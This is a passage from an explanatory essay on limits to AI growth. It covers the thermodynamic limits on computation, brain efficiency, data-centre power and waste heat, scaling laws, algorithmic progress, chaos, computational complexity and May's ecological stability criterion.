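| Landauer limit, 1,000 erasures per 8-bit operation | 3 × 10^17 | 10^13 | 4.5 |
| Best conventional chip, 16-bit operations | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.3 |

Only the last row describes something engineers could approach by improving what they already make. That row excludes reversible logic, analogue circuits, optical links and designs that compute inside memory.

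### What chips achieve now

An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second and draws 700 watts. This gives the 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in the table, a seventh of the 10^13 that Davidson and colleagues use. Lower precision accounts for part of the difference, since under the square rule the same chip could reach at most 5.6 × 10^12 with 8-bit numbers. The H100 also dates from 2022, and newer chips are more efficient. So 10^13 is fair for a recent chip working at low precision but generous for the H100. Using the H100's 16-bit rating instead would widen the gap by less than one order of magnitude, while the choice between ten erasures and 1,000 changes it by two.

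A calculation made for another purpose gives a similar result. According to *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025), digital hardware spends about 5 × 10^12 kT to recognise one handwritten digit with a small neural network. The network performs 26,432 multiplications, each followed by an addition, so the hardware does about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The paper proposes a device that would use random thermal motion to do the same task for about 10^5 kT, over ten million times less. That estimate comes from a simulation of a tiny network, and nobody has shown that such a device could run a language model.

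Chips also do less computation per joule in use than they are rated for. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) cites a survey in which the average data centre draws 1.56 times as much power as its computers do, mainly because of cooling and power delivery. If H100s in such a data centre drew full power but ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the whole site would get about 3.6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a mid-range figure of 1.8 joules for each token a language model writes, and roughly 10^12 operations per token. That is about 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, which roughly agrees with the first estimate.

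*Photons = Tokens* also reports a far larger gap, with present hardware about 5 × 10^19 times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. This figure compares the 1.8 joules used per token with the minimum energy needed to erase about 12 bits, roughly enough to specify one token. The calculation therefore treats the trillion operations the model needs to choose the token as waste. The relevant comparison for chip design is the energy used by a single gate, which the same paper puts at a thousand to a million times the Landauer limit.

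### The software figure

To estimate how much AI software could still improve, Davidson and colleagues compare an AI model with a person. They estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 operations a second for about thirty years. For the model, they use GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote. They put its training compute at 10^29 FLOP by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If one of GPT-6's operations is equivalent to one of the brain's, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, a gap of five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for ways software could learn more efficiently than the brain, such as better teaching material and algorithms free of biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

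OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there seems to be no reliable public estimate of the computation used to train it. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that the largest training run at the time used roughly 10^26 FLOP and that training computation was growing 4.2-fold a year. If that growth continued for two years, the largest run would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a fiftieth of the assumed budget. With that figure, the gap between the model and the brain falls from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and the middle estimate for software falls from 13 to about 11.

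A correction of that size is small compared with the range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. That range comes from work Davidson had not yet published, and it spans a factor of a hundred million. The comparison with a lifetime of learning also ignores evolution, which shaped the brain's structure before birth, while a language model starts from random parameters. If the brain's efficiency depends heavily on that inherited structure, a designer can't count on matching its 10^24 FLOP. The brain is evidence that learning can be very efficient, but we can't infer from it how much more efficient another system could be.

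### Whether the brain is already near the limit

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the brain's power use as 20 watts and a single modern GPU's as more than 1,000. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 35 times the H100's 16-bit rating. Nobody knows how many operations a second the brain performs, so this ratio could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

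Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that prompted a long dispute on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the brain has almost no room for improvement in energy use. Cannell reasons in three steps:

- A bit that must be reliable needs up to about 1 electronvolt of energy, some 50 times the Landauer limit.
- A wire behaves like a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which spends at least this minimum to pass a bit on. The brain's wiring then needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.
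- A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, multiplies signals in analogue form. Doing so with 8-bit accuracy takes about 100,000 charge carriers, which adds a similar amount of power.

Cannell estimates that the brain spends about 10 watts on computing, which would put it within roughly an order of magnitude of the limit. He puts GPUs within one or two orders of magnitude. If he is right, a machine that matched the brain would already have used up most of the possible gains in hardware efficiency, and a sudden leap far beyond human ability would be less likely.

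*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes every step. A reliable bit must store more energy than the Landauer limit, but a machine needs to dissipate only kT ln 2 and can recover the rest. Cannell estimates that an analogue multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, but physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue, and the minimum for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit also requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without dissipating energy.

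Cannell answered that he meant conventional, irreversible computers, and he agreed that he should say so more carefully. He thereby conceded the main point, because his limit comes from known engineering and a practical way to recover energy would let computers exceed it.

Cannell's account of wires has a further problem, which affects conventional computers too. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports on a small forum contest about the question, describes an entrant's counterexample. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and can in theory deliver 160 billion bits a second. It therefore uses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below the minimum of 10 that Cannell had proposed. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected to modelling a wire as tiles that hold separate bits and copy them to one another. He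 argued that when the voltage on a short chip wire rises smoothly, it rises along the whole wire together.

The example shows that the tile model is not a law of physics, although a thick cable is a poor model for the thin wires on a chip, which do use 10 to 100 femtojoules. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had given a talk in support of Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical". Cannell's estimate for GPUs has held up better, and Ho and colleagues reached a similar figure by a different method.

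Neuroscientists have found a physical limit on how thin nerve fibres can usefully be. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Simon Laughlin of the University of Cambridge explains that nerve fibres carry signals through tiny protein valves, which heat can open by accident. A thin fibre has so few valves that one opening by accident can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Laughlin still doubts that brain function has any hard limit, and expects diminishing returns instead. His finding also applies only to nerve cells, since chip designers can change materials, whereas brains have kept the same basic parts as they evolved.

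Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, that would not cap machine intelligence, because a machine can use more power than the brain's 20 watts. The computers in the largest AI data centre draw as much power as 50 million brains.

### Moving data between chips

Arithmetic accounts for a small part of a chip's energy use. Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules to fetch one bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about as much energy as 500 operations on it. Engineers compensate by reusing each number many times after fetching it.

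During training, chips also spend time waiting for each other. They split each batch of text between them, combine their results and update the parameters before starting the next batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled three-month training runs and estimated that, above about 10^28 FLOP, chips in an ordinary cluster begin to lose much of their time waiting for data. Faster links that were already on sale raise this threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. Near 10^31 FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible because each batch takes a minimum time that extra chips cannot shorten.

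The limit of 10^31 FLOP follows from the minimum time for one multiplication step, which is about 9 microseconds including communication. A model with 100 blocks needs 400 such steps in sequence for each batch. That takes 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2 billion batches fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model could read about 9 × 10^15 tokens. A common rule for training is about 20 tokens per parameter, which would give 4 × 10^14 parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

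The limit grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of the delay. Cutting the delay tenfold, to 0.9 microseconds, would allow a run a hundred times larger. Light needs slightly longer than that to cross a 300-metre data centre, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present hardware could achieve a shorter delay. Bigger batches or models with fewer, wider layers could raise the limit further, but beyond a certain size a bigger batch stops improving training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their figures could be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

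This is the first limit discussed here that is close to current practice. It applies only to a single training run that must finish in a set time, so a company could still add computation by running more copies of a finished model.

### Electricity, chips and money

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, as the largest AI data centre as of November 2026. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

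These three sites could together draw 2.8 gigawatts. Running at that level all year, they would use almost 0.1 per cent of the roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity the world uses each year. Davidson and colleagues assumed that all AI chips together use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, so their estimate is probably out of date, and some of the hundredfold growth they allowed for has already happened.

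Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. To use 30 per cent of the world's electricity, AI would need about 1,000 gigawatts, which would cost some $44 trillion at that price. Electricity is a much smaller expense. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of power in five years. If chips became very cheap, though, electricity would set a minimum price for computation, and the 200-fold limit on conventional chips would limit how much computation a fixed budget could buy.

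Building this much takes time as well as money. A gigawatt site needs a grid connection, which can take years if it requires new transmission lines or large transformers. Its chips need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A shortage of grid capacity or memory can hold back growth for years, but more power lines and factories would end it.

More efficient chips may not reduce energy use. *Photons = Tokens* argues that each tenfold fall in the cost of using a language model has raised demand more than tenfold, so that total energy use keeps rising.

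### The heat the Earth can shed

The planet can lose the heat from computers only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, this limit on heat loss will be AI's main bottleneck "in the coming decades", ahead of data and capital. They define a maximum rate of heat release beyond which ecosystems would collapse, but give no number for it.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, provide a way to estimate one. In their simple climate model, waste heat of Q watts per square metre warms the planet by

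ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin), A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3) and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). All human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre, which the formula converts into a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap 2.7. For now, the carbon dioxide from a gas-fired data centre is a much bigger problem for the climate than its heat.

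By the formula, using about 80 times as much energy as today would warm the planet by one degree. Roughly 500 times would warm it by 6 degrees, which Balbi and Lingam cite as possibly enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. A rise of about 42 degrees, at which the planet might begin to lose its oceans, would take more than 4,000 times today's use.

Solar panels add some heat to the Earth, although Zhu and Zhu consider solar and wind power safe because they only redirect energy that the Sun already supplies. Dark panels absorb light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected, and Balbi and Lingam show that even ideal panels add heat equal to about 30 per cent of the power they produce. If the 3,000-fold increase in the Forethought estimate refers to all the energy people use, it comes to about 60,000 terawatts, more than a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and ideal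 panels would warm the planet by about 10 degrees. If it refers only to electricity, panels with 20 per cent efficiency would still have to cover an area about equal to all the land on Earth. Limiting warming to one degree reduces the 5.5 orders of magnitude for energy on Earth to between 4 and 4.5.

Heat therefore limits what people can build on Earth, but money would run out long before they reached that limit. Eighty times today's energy use is about 1,700 terawatts. At $44 billion per gigawatt, data centres using that much power would cost several hundred times what the world produces in a year. Costs would have to fall enormously before heat could become the main limit.

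Moving computers into orbit would remove their heat from the Earth's energy budget. But a vacuum insulates, as Zhu and Zhu point out, so an orbiting data centre can cool itself only by radiation. At 300 kelvin, a flat panel radiating from both sides gives off about 920 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt centre would need more than a square kilometre of panel.

### Which of these limits are physical

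Physics alone sets the Landauer limit for irreversible operations, the maximum speed of signals, the rate at which a planet radiates heat and the output of the Sun. Present practice is far from all of these limits except signal speed. Chips would have to become tens of thousands of times more efficient, or energy use would have to grow about eightyfold, before any of the other three mattered much.

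The 200-fold limit on conventional chips and most of the delay between chips are engineering limits. The batch size that training can use well depends on today's algorithms. A new kind of chip or a new training method could move any of these limits, but there is no guarantee of either.

The limits that developers face now are economic: the cost of data centres, the wait for a grid connection and the supply of memory. These affect how quickly computation grows more than how far it can eventually grow, and developers can ease all of them by spending more. How much they will spend depends on what the extra computation is worth.

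## What more computation buys

To turn a limit on operations into a limit on capability, we need to know how much each extra operation improves a model. The best-measured relationship of this kind is the scaling law, a fitted formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as computation, data or model size grows.

### The scaling law

Researchers call the prediction error the loss. In bits, it is the average of −log₂ p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. A model with a loss of 3 bits per token typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight, and one with a loss of 2 bits gives it one in four.

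When developers train a series of models with more and more computation C, the loss closely follows

loss = L∞ + a/C^α

where a and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation. No model can be certain which name a novelist will choose for a new character, for instance. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more computation can remove.

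The exponent α determines how much more computation a given improvement takes. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much computation, which is 2^10, or about 1,000 times as much, if α is 0.1, and 2^20, or about a million times as much, if α is 0.05.

If the exponent is known, a limit on loss can be calculated from a limit on hardware. Davidson and colleagues estimated that better chips and energy captured on Earth could increase computation by 11 orders of magnitude. That would cut the reducible loss by 92 per cent at an exponent of 0.1, and by 72 per cent at 0.05. The formula sets no ceiling short of perfect prediction, since the loss keeps falling towards L∞ without reaching it.

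The exponent depends partly on how researchers fit the curve. An influential OpenAI study from 2020 found an exponent of about 0.05 for computation, using a formula with no irreducible loss. Google DeepMind's 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after the model it produced, included an irreducible loss and found exponents of about 1/3 for the number of parameters and the amount of data. It also found that developers should increase the two in equal proportion. Training computation is proportional to parameters times data, so each then grows as the square root of computation, and an exponent of 1/3 becomes 1/6. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much computation, compared with about a million times for an exponent of 0.05. Part of this gap comes from the fitting, because a curve that levels off above zero looks shallower when it is fitted with a formula that falls towards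 zero.

### Coveney and Succi's wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, draw a pessimistic conclusion from the 2020 exponents by comparing language models with scientific simulations, for which researchers routinely calculate how much computation a more accurate answer needs. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by random sampling, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times the work. Simulation scientists already consider that demanding. For a language model, the same improvement takes 10^10 times the work if the exponent is 0.1, and 10^20 times if it is 0.05. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, hardware could provide about 10^20 times more computation, but only if people capture the Sun's entire output.

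Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science. Their arithmetic is correct, but they treat the loss as an error that could fall to zero. If more than a tenth of the present loss is irreducible, no amount of computation can make the total ten times smaller. They also concede that the loss is only a "pseudo-metric" of quality. A slightly wrong word often does no harm, and pushing the loss too low can make a model's output worse.

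A wall in the strict sense is a point where extra resources make results worse. Coveney and Succi illustrate this with a computer that estimates the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate until the spacing reaches about 0.001 in ordinary single-precision arithmetic, below which rounding errors make it worse. Despite their paper's title, they acknowledge that language models have shown no such reversal so far. They object instead to the resources that further progress would require.

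Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are so small. The layers of a neural network can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs with many more extreme values, and a distribution in which extremes are common takes far more data to estimate. Chance correlations also multiply as a dataset grows. This is a plausible reason for slow learning, but they do not calculate an exponent from it, and they say the outcome depends heavily on the details of the network.

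After critics objected that the loss need not fall to zero, Coveney and Succi replied with a third author. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, add an irreducible loss to the formula and calculate a "running" exponent, the percentage by which the total loss falls for each one per cent increase in resources. It works out as

running exponent = α × reducible loss / total loss

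If 15 per cent of the loss is reducible, an α of 1/3 gives a running exponent of only 0.05. Succi and colleagues conclude that scaling is unsustainable whichever formula one uses. But the running exponent shrinks as a model improves, and would be zero for a perfect predictor. A low value could mean that further progress takes too much computation or that the model has little left to learn.

Succi and colleagues also argue from geometry. Suppose a model has to learn a smooth function of d independent quantities, and it divides the space of possible inputs into N small cubes of side s, so that N = s^−d. If the model fits a sloping plane inside each cube, the error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴, which equals N^(−4/d). The exponent is therefore 4/d. They put d at around 100 for language models, which gives 0.04. For rough, irregular data the exponent would be smaller still.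 They infer that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. This doesn't follow, because they introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, so the true value could be higher.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes a different formula for the exponent, γ/(2β), when models are short of data. Here γ is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context, and β is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. If this formula holds generally, how quickly models improve with more data depends mainly on the language, and a better network might not change it much.

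### Loss and capability

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2022, and again in an essay for Fortune (2025), that the measures that have scaled, such as loss, do not capture what matters. He meant this as a warning to optimists, but it applies equally to Coveney and Succi, because a slow fall in loss does not show that intelligence is growing slowly if the two need not move together.

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose a mathematical proof has 1,000 tokens and only ten of them require insight. If a model's probability of getting each of those ten right rises from 50 to 99 per cent, its average loss falls by about 0.01 bits per token, which would barely show on a graph. Its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 to 90 per cent.

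Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability without using loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitting all the scores together places every model and benchmark on a single scale, even though no model took every test. The weakness of the method is that it reduces capability to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues found, for example, that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

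On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The scale also tracks the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, and a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Together these multiply effective compute by 10 to 30 each year. A tenfold increase in effective compute has therefore come with time horizons four to eight times as long, while an exponent of 0.1 implies that the same increase cuts the reducible loss by only a fifth.

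Both descriptions can be true of the same models, so a small exponent for loss does not show that more computation adds little capability. However, the comparison is rough because it attributes the whole gain to effective compute, although developers also improved their data and taught models to reason at length. No theory guarantees that the relation will continue.

### Better algorithms

A better algorithm can either reduce the computation needed for a given loss by a constant factor or raise the exponent. A constant threefold saving has the same effect as tripling the computation, which cuts the reducible loss by about 10 per cent if the exponent is 0.1. The benefit of raising the exponent grows with the size of the model.

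Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. To find out which inventions produced this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the computation by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total reduction by a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together achieved only a factor of 7.9, because their effects partly overlapped.

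The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, with the transformer. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widened as the loss fell because the transformer had a larger exponent. Later refinements of the transformer left that exponent almost unchanged.

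Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the much larger models of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and from Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data, both of which help more as computation grows. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude and could be badly wrong. They also cite a critique suggesting that the original 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high.

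If their account is right, much of what looks like steady invention is a by-product of spending more on computation, and algorithmic progress would also slow if computation stopped growing. Some software gains would then be unavailable without more hardware, which complicates the estimate by Davidson and colleagues. They added 13 orders of magnitude for software to the remaining room for hardware growth as if the two were independent.

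For now, though, both are growing. At an exponent of 0.1, the growth in training computation alone would halve the reducible loss in a little over four years. Including the gains from algorithms shortens this to between two and three years. Coveney and Succi calculate that if data doubles every year, what a model learns from it doubles only every ten years. They use the same exponent, but their time is much longer because they assume slower growth in the inputs.

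### Computation spent while answering

The scaling laws discussed so far cover training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can also improve a model's output by applying more computation when people use it, and this gain does not appear in the training curve.

The simplest way to use more computation is to have a model attempt a problem many times. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a program can check the answers, then 100 independent attempts succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time, and 300 attempts do so 95 per cent of the time, with no change to the trained model. The method works well for computer code and formal proofs, which programs can check automatically. It works much less well for a business strategy, and it fails if the model has no chance of producing the right answer. Writing out a long chain of reasoning is a more flexible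 way to use extra computation, because the model can build on earlier steps and correct them.

Coveney and Succi offer GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, as an example of diminishing returns. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-4o, and they found that it improved mostly at writing and expressing empathy. Ho, Denain and colleagues score GPT-4o at 1.77 for capability and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. But they score o1-mini, a small model that reasons before answering, at 2.16, and the more powerful reasoning model o3 at 2.51. OpenAI also gave its reasoning models extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of computation spent on answering. It does show that the disappointing return on GPT-4.5's size was not a limit on language models in general.

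Coveney and Succi say that their paper covers only ordinary language models and that the loss is an even poorer guide to reasoning models. They still doubt that systems built from language models can escape the problem. They see more promise in systems where a language model proposes ideas and other components test them.

### Energy and intelligence

Some researchers have tried to derive an energy limit on intelligence directly, without first working out how much intelligence a given amount of computation yields. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines the intelligence I of a system as a weighted sum of its scores on a fixed list of tasks. Watts per intelligence is then P/I, where P is the power the system uses, so lower values are better.

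To find a minimum, Perrier assumes that intelligence can be at most proportional to N, the number of irreversible operations:

I ≤ yN

where y is the "yield", the most intelligence that one such operation can provide. Each irreversible operation costs at least the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, and real hardware multiplies that cost by an overhead factor F. Over a running time τ,

P/I ≥ F × kT ln 2/(yτ)

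Improvement can therefore come from reducing the overhead or raising the yield. Perrier treats the overhead of real hardware as much greater than one, so today's machines are far above the minimum.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Perrier defends the assumption by arguing that an intelligent system must compare possible futures and discard most of them, which erases information. But with Bennett's reversible method, a machine could explore any number of futures without erasing its intermediate results, so the yield could be enormous. No law of physics sets a value for y, so the formula cannot be used to calculate how intelligent a machine with a given power supply could be. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies.

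Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use two measures, one for learning and one for control:

- Thermodynamic epiplexity per joule is the number of new bits of structure that a system stores about its environment, divided by the energy it uses. For a robot in a maze, the structure might be the layout of the walls.
- Empowerment per joule measures how much a system's actions can determine what it later observes, again divided by energy. A robot that can reliably move to any of eight distinguishable positions has 3 bits of empowerment.

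For learning, they derive a maximum of 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature, which is the Landauer limit. The limit applies because a system with finite memory has to erase old information to make room for new. The maximum holds only if the total energy includes the energy used to prepare blank memory, since a reversible machine given memory that is already blank can copy information into it with almost no heat. For control, they offer the same figure only as a plausible yardstick.

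As an example, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two open language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, trained on the same text in the same order. On a test of predicting words, the larger model needs 2.98 bits per token and the smaller one 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so each extra joule saved about 0.1 bits.

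The example's figure is more than 21 orders of magnitude below the maximum, but the two measure different things. The maximum concerns structure stored in the model, while the example counts bits saved on a test. A test a thousand times longer would have given 100 bits per joule for the same two models. Takahashi and Hayashi say that the result depends on such conventions and that their measures are not a universal score of intelligence.

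They place present hardware many orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. If the loss follows a scaling law with an exponent of 0.1, then after a tenfold increase in training energy, the next joule reduces the loss by about one-thirteenth as much. They attribute these diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering losses, such as moving data and cooling, not to thermodynamics.

### Chaotic systems

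The task itself can set a ceiling, however much computation is available. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast remains useful for

doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error/initial error)

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days. The error can double about ten more times before the forecast fails. Extending it by another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

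Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue from this that even an arbitrarily intelligent machine would face low ceilings on some tasks. Their main example in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, is the weather. More than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations predict it less accurately than historical averages for the same place do. Better instruments and larger computers can extend this period, but quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements, and chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects visible events.

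They apply the same idea to people. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the whole brain does. If it does, a superintelligent machine might be unable to predict how a person would respond to a message, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. Simulating a whole brain might also require modeling it in much finer detail than the level of individual neurons.

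The mathematics is sound, and no advance in AI could overturn it, but it restricts detailed, long-range prediction, which is only one kind of task. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not, much as climate is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. In more complicated cases, the statistics also change unpredictably.

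Prediction also matters less to someone who can intervene. A pilot can't forecast turbulence an hour ahead, but only needs to correct the aircraft's course as each gust arrives. Faster and better corrections help even if forecasts can't improve. Chaos therefore limits how far ahead a very capable system could predict much more than it limits what the system could do.

### Hard problems

Computer scientists have identified many problems for which the work seems to grow extremely fast with size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. Faster machines help little, as with the search for a secret key. If a method takes twice as long for each additional city, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

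The technologist Ramez Naam has used this kind of difficulty to argue against runaway self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he reasons, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. Similarly, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold expects people to keep a role because some problems are provably hard for computers.

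*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, breaks the general argument into a series of premises: most important tasks are computationally hard, so even the best system can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals; solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly larger rewards; and those extra rewards have small long-term consequences. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but disputes every one of them.

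Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, yet computers play both far better than people.

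Approximation does not help with every task. Modern cryptography relies on problems for which a nearly correct answer is useless, and for some other problems even finding a good approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. Where approximation does work well, the limit is how little improvement remains. A superintelligent route planner could shorten that world tour by less than 0.05 per cent, because existing programs have already come that close to the shortest possible route.

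Gwern also objects that complexity theory ignores constant factors and available resources. Two systems can face the same explosive growth in difficulty while one runs a million times faster or has a million times as many processors. Naam's calculation holds computation fixed, and the AI in it designs a mind inferior to its own even though it could copy itself.

Some people draw a still stronger conclusion from problems that no computer can solve, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, argues that a system improving itself does not need to solve this general problem. It only has to analyse the changes it is considering, and it can set aside any it cannot understand.

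Small advantages can matter more than the hardness argument implies. In Gwern's chess example, a leading program from 2016 has a rating 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, so its expected score in a single game is 94 per cent. If it has a 94 per cent chance of winning each game and there are no draws, it wins a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. Likewise, an investor who beats the market by one percentage point a year can end up far richer after several decades.

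Comparing brains suggests that more computation can have large consequences even when returns diminish. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than these numbers, yet people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure, and human culture explains part of the difference. The example shows only that small gains can have large effects. Whether they do depends on whether the gains accumulate. Small advantages accumulate from move to move in chess, but in weather forecasting the errors accumulate, so a slightly better forecaster can predict only a little further ahead.

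## Why complexity might make a system unstable

A ceiling on intelligence could come from limits on computation or from complexity collapse, in which a system becomes too complex to stay stable. The idea of complexity collapse has a respected precursor in mathematical ecology, which shows what has to grow before a system becomes unstable.

### May's criterion

In the 1960s most ecologists believed that complexity made ecosystems more stable, as Dunne recounts in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*. In 1972 the physicist Robert May showed that in a simple mathematical model, complexity makes them less stable.

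May's model has n parts, such as the species in a forest, resting at an equilibrium. After a disturbance, each part on its own would return to equilibrium, and May chose the unit of time so that the rate of return is 1. He then connected the parts at random. Any part affects any other with probability C, called the connectance. The strength of each effect is a random number of typical size σ, as likely to be negative as positive. When n is large, the whole system almost certainly returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance if

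σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly moves away from it if the left-hand side is greater than 1.

The square root appears because the effects partly cancel. About nC other parts push on each part, some up and some down, and the sum of that many random pushes has a typical size of σ√(nC). The system is stable as long as this combined push is weaker than each part's own tendency to return to equilibrium.

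With a strength of 0.3 and a connectance of 0.1, a system of 100 parts is stable, because the left-hand side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95. With 120 parts it is 0.3 × √12, or 1.04, so the system is unstable, although the individual links are no stronger. The threshold is 111 parts. In systems this small the formula gives only the likely outcome, but the transition becomes sharper as n grows.

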